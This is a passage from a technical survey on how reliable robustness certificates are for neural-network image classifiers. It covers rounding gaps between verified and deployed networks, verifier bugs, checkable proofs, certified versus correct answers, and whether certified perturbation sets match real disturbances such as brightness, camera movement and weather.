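A manufacturer could in principle avoid the gap by verifying the program that runs in the car, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs on 912 pieces of neural-network code for which they had already established the correct verdicts. The pieces ranged from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers returned the correct verdict in 11 percent of runs and a wrong one in 3 percent. In the rest, they ran out of time or memory, or stopped without a verdict.

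The 3 percent figure is a share of all runs, including those that reached no conclusion. Of the 1,018 definite verdicts, 225 were wrong, or 22 percent. Of these, 215 were false alarms, in which a tool reported a fault that did not exist. The other 10 were false proofs, out of 265 proofs, and all came from one tool, PeSCo. None of the eight tools is a specialised neural-network verifier, so these rates don't measure how often α,β-CROWN is wrong.

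Scale is the more serious problem for a manufacturer. Manino and colleagues conclude that the tools cannot reliably check more than one layer at a time, although the tools' results have improved over the years.

### Which faults need a hostile designer

| Fault | Can it arise by accident? | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour that depends on number format or order of addition | Very unlikely on the scale that Szász and colleagues showed | A supplier builds it into the network |
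| Near tie inside a perturbation set | Yes, if the proof only just succeeds | An attacker searches for such an input, as Jia and Rinard did |
| Bug in the verifier | Yes | A supplier designs a network that triggers the bug |

A manufacturer that trains its own road-sign classifier mainly has to deal with near ties and bugs. One that buys a classifier and accepts it because of its certificates also has to consider deliberate deception.

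A simple precaution against near ties is to prove that the margin stays above a chosen threshold, such as 0.01, instead of just above zero. The largest margin that Jia and Rinard overcame was 0.00032, and most were far smaller. They warn that such thresholds provide no guarantee, since a hostile designer can scale up the scores and the rounding errors with them. For a similar type of network built without hostile intent, a threshold well above the measured rounding errors still seems worthwhile.

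### Proofs that another program can check

A proof of robustness may depend on millions of steps inside a large program, the verifier. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a whole mature verifier correct is close to infeasible. Some researchers therefore make the verifier write out its proof so that a much smaller program, the proof checker, can check it.

A simple proof of this kind is a list of inequalities to add together. Suppose a counterexample would have to satisfy x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0.7 and y ≥ 0.5. Adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 1.2, which contradicts the first, so no counterexample exists. The verifier may need a long search to find the right inequalities, but the checker only has to add them up. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a format in which every number is an exact fraction, so that the checker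 never rounds.

Checkers differ in how much trust they deserve. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's built-in checker is an ordinary C++ program that itself uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports the first checker for neural-network verification with a proof of its own correctness. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, combine Marabou with another solver and write proofs in a standard format for an independent checker. They obtained valid proofs in the vast majority of cases, but note that few verifiers can produce proofs.

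One obstacle is the size of the proofs. Verifiers store many intermediate results that the final proof doesn't need, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method for removing them. Another obstacle is that some verifiers save time by proving results on a simplified network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), which describes work in progress, adds a second proof that the simplified network covers everything the original can do.

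A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier. But if the proof is about a network computed in exact real-number arithmetic, checking it doesn't show that the result holds for the network deployed in the car.

### What the formally verified certifier proves

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved it correct. This was feasible because they used Lipschitz bounds, which need much less code than a search. The certifier first computes the bounds and then uses them to certify individual answers, calculating with exact fractions.

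The proof covers both stages of the program. It establishes that, whenever the program certifies a list of scores, local robustness holds at every input for which the network produces exactly those scores. The guarantee has four important limits:

- It takes several facts of linear algebra as axioms, without proving them.
- It applies to fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms, which rules out most image classifiers in current use.
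- It measures the radius in Euclidean distance.
- It describes the network in real-number arithmetic.

The last limit is a recurrence of the original problem. The theorem is about the scores of the exact network, but in use the certifier receives scores that the deployed program has already rounded. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work.

The verified program certified 95.74 percent of 10,000 test digits at a radius of 0.3, almost the same as the 95.76 percent certified by the unverified program that inspired it. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes, after which each answer took about 8 milliseconds. On CIFAR-10, computing the bounds took 19 hours, and the network had an ordinary accuracy of only 57.7 percent and a certified accuracy of 35.95 percent at a radius of 0.141.

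### Bounds for the arithmetic in the car

To close the gap, the verifier's bounds must also cover the rounded computation. Szász and colleagues show that this is possible when the program always performs the same operations in the same order. The verifier must then follow that order, using the same number format and rounding rules. These requirements rule out many of the optimizations that make graphics processors fast.

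Some verifiers widen their bounds to allow for rounding in a straightforward implementation. Jia and Rinard warn that switching to Winograd convolution or to a chip that uses 16-bit numbers could invalidate the result. They recommend that these verifiers state their requirements for the program that runs the network.

Another option is to simplify the network's arithmetic. Whole numbers have the same sum in any order, as long as the result fits in memory. A network that uses only whole numbers can therefore behave identically on every correct chip, and a verifier can model it exactly. Jia and Rinard point to networks with binary weights and activations as the extreme case. Simpler arithmetic makes a proof easier to transfer to the car, but a proof exists only if the network is robust enough, and no verifier found one for the binary road-sign classifiers in the 2026 competition.

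### Changes after certification

Engineers often change a network between verification and use. For example, quantization stores its weights with fewer digits, commonly as 8-bit whole numbers, to save memory and time. For weights between −1 and 1, the stored values are then about 0.008 apart, a gap far larger than ordinary 32-bit rounding errors.

Rounding can invalidate the proof for the small network used earlier to explain verifiers. Its margin is s = h1 − h2 − 0.1, and branch and bound proved that the network outputs class A when each coordinate changes by up to 0.2 from (0.8, 0.2). Suppose a chip rounds every stored constant down to a multiple of 0.25. The weights of 1 and −1 stay the same, but −0.1 becomes −0.25. At (0.8, 0.2) the margin is still positive, at 0.35, so an ordinary test there passes. At (0.6, 0.4), which the certificate covers, the margin is now −0.05 and the network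 outputs class B.

The safest response is to verify the quantized network itself. Alternatively, the old certificate remains valid if someone can prove that, everywhere in the perturbation set, quantization changes the margin by less than the original network's smallest margin. In the example, the smallest margin was 0.1 and the change was 0.15, so this alternative fails.

A compiler, which translates the network into instructions for a particular chip, can cause similar problems without changing the original file. It may merge layers or choose a faster algorithm, which can change the rounding. A new compiler version is therefore a reason to review the assurance argument, even if the weights are the same.

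Retraining always requires new certificates, and these may be much worse than the old ones because certified accuracy varies so much between random seeds.

### What the assurance argument has to state

To support the deployed network premise, the road-sign team needs four statements, each with its own evidence:

- Identity: the network in the car comes from the file that the verifier analysed, and the team has verified or justified every conversion in between. A checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, can confirm that two copies are identical.
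- Arithmetic: the proof covers the car's number format, rounding and order of operations, or the smallest proved margin exceeds a justified limit on the rounding error.
- Hardware: every combination of chip, compiler and library in the fleet computes in this way. The team can run the same pictures on each combination and compare the scores, although this only checks the pictures it runs.
- Trust in the tool: the verifier's proofs are correct.

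In aviation, DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool, or show that it is fit for its task, if it replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output. A verifier that runs on graphics processors and relies on several outside libraries would be hard to qualify. If it wrote out its proofs, a much smaller program could check them, and the team could concentrate on qualifying that program.

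Without such proofs, the team can at least test the verifier on problems with known answers. SoundnessBench provides some, and the 2025 competition included 100 problems that its organisers had built from logical formulas, half of them with counterexamples. A verifier that fails these tests is unsuitable, but one that passes may still have bugs. A second verifier can help confirm a result if it shares no important library with the first.

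## Why a stable answer need not be a correct one

A program that answers "dog" to every picture has a robustness certificate at every input and at any radius, but is useless as a classifier. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives this example. The premise that the label is correct excludes such programs. That premise can fail because the network's answer is wrong at the original input, or because the right answer changes somewhere inside the perturbation set while the network's answer stays the same.

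### Astuteness

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, combine accuracy and robustness in one measure, which they call astuteness. In the version that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, use, a classifier f is astute at an input x with the true label y and radius r if

f(x′) = y for every input x′ within r of x.

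The only difference from local robustness is that y replaces f(x). A classifier's astuteness is the probability that this condition holds for a random labelled example. If a collection contains ten kinds of animal, including dogs, in equal numbers, the program that always answers "dog" is robust at 100 percent of the pictures but astute at 10 percent.

Brau and colleagues call the same probability robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the usual lower bound on it for a set of test pictures.

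### What a car can compute on the road

A team has labels for its test pictures, but not for the pictures a car takes on the road. Certifying that an answer is correct there would require the true label at that moment, and Brau and colleagues note that no current method comes close to providing it.

| Result | Needs the true label? | Where a team can compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for one answer | No | On the road, if the method is fast enough |
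| Share of inputs with a certificate | No | On the road |
| Certified accuracy | Yes | On labelled test data |
| Certificate with the true label in its definition | Yes | On labelled test data |

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) contains an example for the last row. The paper covers attacks that alter one small region of a picture, as a sticker would. One of the methods it compares certifies a picture only if the classifier gives the true label to every version of it with a region masked out. This method certified one of 8,751 misclassified pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Wrong answers rarely qualify because the check uses the true label, but nobody could apply it on the road, where the true label is unknown.

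A certificate that needs no label can still protect a car against an attack. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The program tries to certify the picture it has received, which somebody may have altered, and abstains if it fails. If it succeeds at radius r, and the alteration was no larger than r, then the original picture lies within r of the received one, so the attack did not change the program's answer.

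However, the original answer may have been wrong. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to 2,048 ImageNet images and reported the share that were certified and the share that were both certified and correctly classified. The last column is calculated from these two shares.

| Network | Radius (Euclidean) | Certified | Certified and correct | Certified answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
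| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.08% | 1 in 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 45.54% | 41.12% | 1 in 10 |
| Vision transformer | 0.25 | 78.96% | 55.23% | 3 in 10 |
| Vision transformer | 0.75 | 59.77% | 48.19% | 1 in 5 |

At a radius of 0.75, the transformer has certificates for 14 percent more of the pictures than ResNet-50, but only about half of this gain comes from correct answers. Counting certificates alone would therefore overstate the improvement.

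Smoothing took 2,000 runs of ResNet-50 per picture, which is a lot of computation for a moving car. Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a check that needs only 51 runs. In exchange, it may pass some answers that an attack has changed, on average for at most 5 percent of future inputs. This limit covers only changed answers, so the check can also pass answers that were wrong before any attack.

### Certificates on manipulated inputs

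Cullen and colleagues argue that it is misleading to describe a certificate's radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, as researchers often do. This description assumes that the input is clean and that the network has classified it correctly. Without that knowledge, the radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of class. If the input is itself an adversarial example, that change may correct the classification.

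This can happen in the small network used earlier to explain verifiers. At (0.8, 0.2) it outputs class A, and no change of less than 0.25 per coordinate alters that. Suppose an attacker moves the input to (0.3, 0.7), where class A is still the right answer. The margin s is now −0.1, so the network outputs class B. The nearest point where its answer can change is (0.55, 0.45), again 0.25 away. A complete verifier would therefore certify the wrong answer up to the same radius as the right one.

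Their theorem shows that, in general, a certificate of a given size may belong to a correct or an incorrect class, so one cannot tell from the certificate alone whether somebody has attacked the input. They illustrate this with a classifier that gives the same class a probability of 0.75 at every input. With a noise level of 0.5, the smoothing formula would certify each of its answers, right or wrong, at a radius of about 0.34.

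Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable and actionable information a certification technique currently provides. They concede that the predicted class cannot change if the attacker is known to stay within the certified radius. In the example, the attacker moved each coordinate by 0.5, twice the radius. Protection on the road therefore depends on a limit on the attacker that the certificate cannot establish.

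The paper's conclusion seems too strong for ordinary pictures. At a radius of 0.75, about 90 percent of ResNet-50's certified answers were correct. Among the pictures without a certificate at that radius, smoothing gave a clear and correct answer for only about 35 percent. A certificate was therefore useful evidence that an answer was correct. A missing certificate was weaker evidence of an error than the paper suggests, since many uncertified answers were also correct.

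An attacker can choose inputs for which this statistical link fails. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) produced wrong answers with large certified radii. In a car that may face attacks, a large radius therefore can't serve as a sign of a correct answer, even if the two usually go together in tests.

The best reply to Cullen and colleagues is that certified accuracy does measure correctness, though only on the test set. If the road-sign team knows that its 10,000 test pictures are unaltered and has labelled them correctly, it can discard every certificate on a wrong answer. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the team lacks this information. Cullen and colleagues accept that the usual description of certificates is accurate in this setting. The team cannot run the same check on the signs the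 car meets on the road, because those signs have no labels.

Whether a stable answer counts as correct also depends on the labels. Yang and colleagues found that SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, contains copies of one picture with different labels, so no classifier can be right about all of them. A safety team would need people to check its labels independently, especially for signs that are hard to read.

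### Whether the right answer stays the same within the radius

Even a correct label applies only to the labelled image. Certified accuracy applies that label to every image in the perturbation set, which assumes that no permitted change turns a 30 sign into an 80 sign. This assumption is almost certainly true at a radius of 1/255, but it needs evidence at larger radii.

Yang and colleagues provide some of this evidence with a property called r-separation. A collection is r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. The regions of radius r around such examples do not overlap, except perhaps at their edges, so a classifier can in principle be right throughout all of them. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier that assigns each input to the class of its nearest example. An input within r of a dog picture is at least r away from every cat picture, so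 "dog" remains the nearest class.

They measured the separation between training pictures of different classes as the largest change to any one pixel value, and they summarize it as three to seven times the usual radius.

| Collection | Usual radius | Smallest separation (2r) | r | r divided by the usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
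| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 18 |

The reported margin is for 2r, but Dong and colleagues repeat it as if it applied to r, which is only 1.5 to 3.7 times the usual radius in the first three datasets. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet also leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images.

A more serious limitation is that the measurements compare only pictures already in the collection. They show that no labelled 3 is too close to a labelled 5, but someone could still alter a 3 until people read it as a 5 without turning it into any existing picture of a 5.

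In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues did this with MNIST. Their program took a digit, found a similar training example of another digit, and altered the original towards it within a fixed limit per pixel. Forty people labelled the results. At a limit of 0.3, at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new digit for 21 of 100 pictures. This limit is below the r of 0.369 in the table, so r-separation had not guaranteed a constant label. At 0.4, the program succeeded with 37 of 100 pictures, and one of the researchers, altering pictures by hand, succeeded with 88 percent.

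They also tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87 percent at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 pictures that the program had altered by up to 0.4, the network's answer matched the original label 96 percent of the time, but matched the label people gave the altered picture only 63 percent of the time. On the hand-made pictures, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The proofs were valid, but they guaranteed a wrong answer wherever the correct label had changed inside a certified region.

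A radius of 0.4 is four times the usual one for MNIST, and the usual radii for colour photographs are much smaller. But there is evidence that even these smaller changes can make pictures harder for people to classify. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three people and GPT-4 classified 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that a leading network had got wrong. From the answers, the researchers judged 727 of these pictures invalid. People's accuracy was on average 25 percent lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, so some of the network's apparent failures were on pictures that people could not read reliably either.

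The same problem can make a network look worse than it is. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) examined counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at radii of 0.03 and 0.05. In one, the network changes its answer from 0 to 6 for a badly written digit that resembles both. The verifier reports a violation of local robustness, although a domain expert might accept either answer.

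To estimate how common such cases are, they used groups of 9 and 13 other networks in place of an expert and accepted any label that about 30 percent of a group chose. By this standard, 6.9 percent of the MNIST counterexamples and 1.95 percent of the CIFAR-10 ones were not real errors. These percentages match the counts for one network per dataset, but the shares over all the networks and radii they list are 5.7 and 3.4 percent.

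They then checked the results for those two networks by hand. For MNIST, their counts imply that 79 of 695 counterexamples, or 11.4 percent, were acceptable answers, slightly below the 12.86 percent they report. For CIFAR-10, the share was about 5.7 percent. When they let the verifier accept any label that the other networks considered plausible, the MNIST share fell to 3.22 percent, and the number of proofs rose from 294 to 307. The researchers made these judgments themselves, and another group might judge some cases differently, but by all of these figures most of the counterexamples were real errors.

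A road-sign team can test this part of the premise by showing people altered pictures from the edge of the perturbation set, including some deliberately altered to look like another sign. Random noise would be too easy a test, because it rarely turns one sign into another. The result sets an upper limit on any sensible radius, because a larger radius may cover more of the dirt and glare on real roads but eventually also covers pictures that people would label differently.

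### A "certificate" that did not cover the answer

Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, reports what looks like a much more serious failure. In this study, a neural network, EEGNet, infers from recordings of brain activity which of four movements a person is imagining. Bindra calculated a Lipschitz constant L for the network by multiplying bounds for its layers. The "certificate" was a check that the network's scores never moved by more than L times the budget, the largest allowed change to the input. The check passed for all nine subjects at every budget. Yet under attack at a budget of 0.25, average accuracy fell from 59.4 to 33.7 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

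The check could hardly have failed. If L is a valid Lipschitz constant for a network, the scores cannot move by more than L times the perturbation budget, even if the network is very fragile. Suppose L is 100, the budget is 0.25 and the margin between the top two scores is 2. The scores can then move by up to 25 and still pass, although a far smaller movement would be enough to change the answer.

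A robustness certificate also requires a margin large enough that the movement cannot change the answer. Bindra applied this stricter test too, counting an answer as safe only if its margin exceeded about √2 × L × budget. No input passed this test at any budget above zero. The attack therefore changed no answer that had a certificate in the usual sense, because no answer had one.

The bound was too loose to certify anything, as products of layer bounds usually are in deep networks, so the study provides no evidence that actual certificates can be false or that accuracy can collapse on certified inputs. The evidence that the network was fragile comes from the attacks, not from the missing certificates. Bindra suggests tighter local estimates as a next step.

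The weak check is useful only for catching mistakes in the calculation of L or in the program, since one of them must be wrong if the scores ever move by more than the limit. A pass does not show that the answer stays the same, let alone that it is correct. EEGNet might still reach the level on a maturity scale that required only "a passed robustness certificate", but a reviewer of an assurance argument could reject the step from bounded scores to an unchanged answer.

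## Whether the certified perturbations are the ones that occur in use

The relevant perturbations premise is that the perturbation set contains the changes that real conditions or an attacker will make. A certificate can hold for the deployed network, with the correct label for every picture in the set, and still not be evidence that the network works in rain. To test the premise, an engineer first has to translate the radius into conditions a camera can encounter.

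### What a radius means in physical terms

In an earlier example, the smoothing formula gave a Euclidean radius of 0.64. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If a disturbance changes all of them equally, each can change by at most 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0016. That is 0.4 of one grey level on the usual scale of 255, too little for an ordinary image file to store. If the disturbance changes only one pixel, and changes its three colour channels equally, each channel can change by at most 0.64/√3, or about 0.37. Turning one black pixel white is a distance of 1.73, so the certificate does not cover it.

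The table gives rough sizes for some hypothetical, fairly mild disturbances of such a photograph.

| Disturbance | Euclidean distance | Largest change to one value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels | 3.0 | About 9 levels |
| Whole picture brighter by 10 levels | 15.2 | 10 levels |
| Slight blur along one edge of a sign | 3.1 | 32 levels |
| The same edge moved by one pixel | 8.7 | 128 levels |
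| Raindrop covering 40 by 40 pixels | 13.9 | 51 levels |
| Sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels | 17.3 | 128 levels |

The edge is 100 pixels long, with a brightness step of half the range. Rotating the camera by one degree moves such an edge by about a pixel if it is 57 pixels from the centre of the picture. The raindrop changes every value it covers by a fifth of the range, and the sticker by half. All six disturbances lie outside a Euclidean radius of 0.64, by factors of about 5 to 27, and outside 8/255, the largest of the usual research radii for colour photographs.

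A camera with more pixels makes this worse. On the earlier picture of 64 by 64 pixels, the same radius allowed every value to change by about one and a half levels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the largest change smoothing can certify for all values at once shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values. The result is essentially the same for non-Gaussian noise that acts on each value independently.

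### Why a larger radius is often impossible

A larger radius helps only if the correct label stays the same throughout the perturbation set. Suppose a 30 sign is small in the picture, and painting over 60 pixels turns the 3 into an 8. If each channel of those pixels changes by 0.8, the Euclidean distance is √180 × 0.8, or about 10.7. Brightening the whole picture by 10 levels is a distance of 15.2. Any Euclidean ball around the original that is large enough to cover this slight brightening also contains a picture of an 80 sign, for which the certified answer would be wrong.

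Measuring distance by the largest change to any single value solves this particular problem. The brightening is then 10 levels and the painted strokes are 204, so a radius between the two separates them. But covering the sticker would take a radius of half the brightness range. At that radius every picture can be turned into the same uniform grey, so no classifier that gives different answers to different pictures could be robust at all of them.

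Well before this point, the competition networks' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by nearly half, between 2/255 and 8/255. Better networks could recover some of the loss, though apparently not all. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* predicts that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 percent however large the networks become. It estimates that human accuracy levels off at about the same point, because of the invalid pictures mentioned earlier. The best network so far reaches 74 percent, and Brau and colleagues report that, by the same prediction, closing the remaining gap would take about a billion times as much computation.

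A sensible radius must exceed the largest disturbance the system should tolerate and stay below the smallest change that alters the correct label. If no such radius exists, the perturbation set needs a different shape.

### From a requirement to a perturbation set

A team that starts from the safety requirement has to find a disturbance that could cause a hazard, measure how large it gets in use, and describe it as a set of images before running the verifier on that set. Teams can be tempted to skip these steps, take whatever radius the verifier can prove, and look for a justification afterwards.

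Suppose the road-sign team suspects low sun, makes test drives with the car's own camera, and finds that brightness shifts by up to 50 levels. It can describe the disturbed pictures as x + b, where x is the original picture and b is a single number between −50/255 and 50/255 added to every value. Some of these pictures are at a Euclidean distance of 76 from the original, more than a hundred times the smoothing radius. Yet the set excludes the forged 80 sign, because every value must change by the same amount. The set is a line segment in the space of pictures, and a ball that contained it would also include an enormous number of pictures that low sun never produces.

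*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) gives a systematic way to find relevant disturbances. It starts from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision, and keeps the 954 that concern changes to a single image. Of 50 image transformations in two software libraries, 45 match entries on the list. The paper studies eight of these, including frost, defocus blur and contrast.

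They then estimate how much each transformation can alter a picture before people become worse at recognising it, using data from about 2,000 people who were asked to recognise cars in altered pictures. They measure each change by the loss of perceived image quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, because pixel distance is a poor guide to what people notice. The limit for artificial frost is 0.84, so they require that a classifier's accuracy not fall for any amount of frost up to that value.

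These limits give a useful upper bound on the perturbation set, since the label becomes doubtful beyond them. The team still has to measure how much frost forms on a windscreen, because that can't be worked out from the limits. Hu and colleagues also check their requirements by testing sample pictures. A team wanting a proof would have to convert the quality score back into parameters that a verifier can handle.

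### The Airbus runway-object study

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed industrial example. Airbus wants classifiers that can warn pilots about objects while an aircraft taxis, and had recorded video on 400 flights over two years. The prototype classifies greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels as aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. It has about 8,000 ReLUs and classifies 85.3 percent of 1,342 test images correctly. Airbus does not plan to use this network in its products.

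Elboher and colleagues asked the verifier Marabou whether the answer on each of the 1,145 pictures could change under three types of disturbance:

- Noise: every pixel may change independently, up to a limit.
- Brightness: every pixel changes by the same amount.
- Contrast: every pixel's difference from a fixed grey value grows or shrinks by the same factor.

The verifier Marabou can handle noise directly. For brightness, an extra layer in front of the network added a single new input to every pixel, so the verifier only had to search over one number. Contrast is harder because it multiplies the picture by a variable factor, and verifiers typically support only linear operations. The picture therefore had to stay fixed, which required a separate network for each picture and ruled out combining contrast with noise.

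The sizes in the table are fractions of the brightness range, except for contrast, where 0.5 means that differences grow or shrink by up to half. The contrast percentages are out of all 1,145 pictures, and the rest are out of the 1,097 whose analysis finished within 80 hours.

| Disturbance | Size | Proved | Refuted | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 97.8% |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 87.3% |
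| Contrast | 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 96.3% |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 73.3% |
| Contrast | 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 21.0% |
| Noise | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 21.4% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 1.3% |
| Noise and brightness | 0.05 and 0.1 | 194 | 371 | 17.7% |

At a noise level of 0.05, nearly half the pictures have no verdict, so the true share of robust pictures could be much higher than 21.4 percent. But at 0.1, Marabou found counterexamples for about three quarters of the pictures. The study avoided about 60 percent of the runs because a proof at one noise level also covers all lower levels, and a counterexample at one level also rules out robustness at all higher levels.

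Elboher and colleagues find the results somewhat reassuring because engineers can partly control sensor noise by choosing and monitoring the camera, whereas outdoor brightness and contrast are hard to predict. That is reasonable, but the comparison is uneven because the noise proofs must cover the worst combination of 1,024 independent changes, which random sensor noise is very unlikely to produce. A program also shrinks the pictures from 224 by 224 pixels before they reach the network. If it averages each block of 7 by 7 pixels, this reduces independent sensor noise by a factor of seven but leaves a uniform brightness change intact. The network may therefore be much more robust to real noise than the table suggests.

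The brightness proofs cover images in which the same number is added to every pixel without capping the result, so a pixel at 0.7 can become 1.2. A real camera would record 1 and lose the detail in bright areas. The certificates do not cover such overexposed pictures, or shadows that darken only half of an object.

In deriving perturbations from a requirement, the study does well at describing disturbances as sets and verifying them, but it does not measure how large they are in use. The sizes are round numbers on a grid, and Elboher and colleagues do not relate them to the brightness changes in the flight videos. An assurance argument could use the 87.3 percent only after somebody had shown that brightness at airports shifts by no more than half the range. It would also have to count the pictures that the network misclassifies even without the disturbance, which lowers certified accuracy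 for this disturbance to about 71 percent.

### Certificates for a moving camera

Rotation and camera movement are harder to describe than brightness because each pixel can take its new value from a different part of the scene. As a camera turns past a sign, one pixel may go from black to white and then to grey. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, by engineers from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, presents a method for flat objects such as road signs and runways. When the object is flat, geometry gives an exact formula for every pixel's value as a function of the camera's position and angle. The method encloses the curve of each pixel's value between straight segments, uses a Lipschitz bound to ensure that the curve stays between them, and passes the result to a verifier.

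The engineers tried this on a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible, which Joby and Safe Intelligence treat as a low-criticality task. They could certify 16 percent of the test pictures for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, though an aircraft on approach moves its camera much farther than that. For rotations of up to one degree, they could certify 1 percent. Nobody had trained the network for robustness. The straight segments also enclose slightly more than the real curves, so a few uncertified pictures may be robust.

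They also tested networks from the verification competition with six types of camera movement, of up to five degrees or one metre. For handwritten digits, the share of robust cases ranged from 5 to 73 percent, depending on the movement. For German road signs, the share was zero for all six movements, although 178 of these checks ran out of time. Turning a picture leaves a black border, and replacing it with a more realistic one did not change the road-sign result.

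The certified angle has a clear meaning, so a team can compare it with how far the camera mount flexes or how accurately mechanics align the camera. The guarantee applies only if the object is flat, nothing blocks the view, and lens distortion has already been corrected.

### Rain, snow and other changes without a formula

No simple formula describes all the pictures that rain can produce. One approach, which *GSmooth* (2022) applies to changes such as zoom blur, is to smooth with random image transformations instead of random noise. This gives a certified range for the strength of the transformation. The resulting networks also did better than earlier ones on most of the common corruptions tested, but the certificate covers only the transformation its designers specified.

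This limitation matters for weather. *From Snow to Rain* (2026), a study of traffic signs in snow and rain, argues that handcrafted transformations miss much of the natural variety in such weather and often fail when the corruption is severe. It favours programs that learn to generate snow texture or rain streaks from real corrupted pictures.

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) uses such a generator to define a perturbation set. The generator takes a clean picture and a list of numbers that controls the corruption, and the set contains every picture it produces while those numbers stay within a given radius. For common corruptions of CIFAR-10 pictures, a radius of 10.2 would have reached the 75th percentile, but randomized smoothing could not certify any examples at that radius.

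Even a successful certificate of this type would cover only the rain that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces large drops on the lens, the proof does not cover them, so the assurance argument also needs evidence that the generated rain resembles real rain. A handcrafted formula is less realistic, but a reviewer can see exactly what it leaves out.

### Whether certified networks also cope better with natural changes

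A certificate for small pixel changes could still give the premise statistical support, though no guarantee, if networks that earn such certificates also handle fog and snow better. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) applied smoothing to corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. Certified radii held up fairly well for noise and other fine-grained changes. For brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow, the average radius fell by more than half in the worst cases, with wrong answers counted as a radius of zero. Other networks, trained for robustness without certificates, stayed accurate on these pictures, so the difficulty of the pictures alone does not explain the drop. Training with Gaussian noise may teach a network to ignore differences between neighbouring pixels, which is little help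 when fog changes a whole area at once. Sun and colleagues improved the radii by training on more varied alterations, so the weakness is not inherent in smoothing.

*CTBENCH* (2024) tested networks trained with interval bounds and related methods on 15 corruptions of handwritten digits. Compared with ordinary training, certified training greatly improved accuracy on some corruptions and considerably reduced it on others, especially brightness. The networks with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the best on corrupted digits, and the pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar. A buyer who chose between two classifiers by certified accuracy would therefore learn little about which copes better with bad weather.

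The 2026 results on camera movement are similar. Networks trained on attacked pictures (adversarial training) were often highly vulnerable to movements such as tilting the camera up or down. They did better with rotation about the viewing axis, which developers commonly include in their training pictures. A team that is worried about snow should test with snow even if it has robustness certificates.

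### When a ball around the input is enough

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues defend norm balls, the sets of all perturbed inputs within a fixed distance of the original. They concede that a real attacker can go outside the ball, and often lacks the complete control over the input that the definition allows. But they consider robustness within a small ball a minimum requirement for security-critical uses.

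One argument for defining perturbations by distance is that nobody can write down formally which pictures look the same to a person. A second neural network could judge this, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. A distance is cruder, but everyone can check it. A certificate also holds against attacks within its radius that nobody has invented yet. As long as the true labels stay constant within that radius, the classifier's certified accuracy on the operational profile is therefore a lower bound on its accuracy against any attacker who stays within the radius.

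Researchers can also use norm balls to build more realistic perturbation sets. The Airbus study represented brightness as a range for one extra input, which is a one-dimensional norm ball. Many networks also have results at the same few radii, so researchers can compare them, which would be difficult if every team used its own model of rain. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates might help to rank risks in this way, but they regard the link as a heuristic with no theoretical backing.

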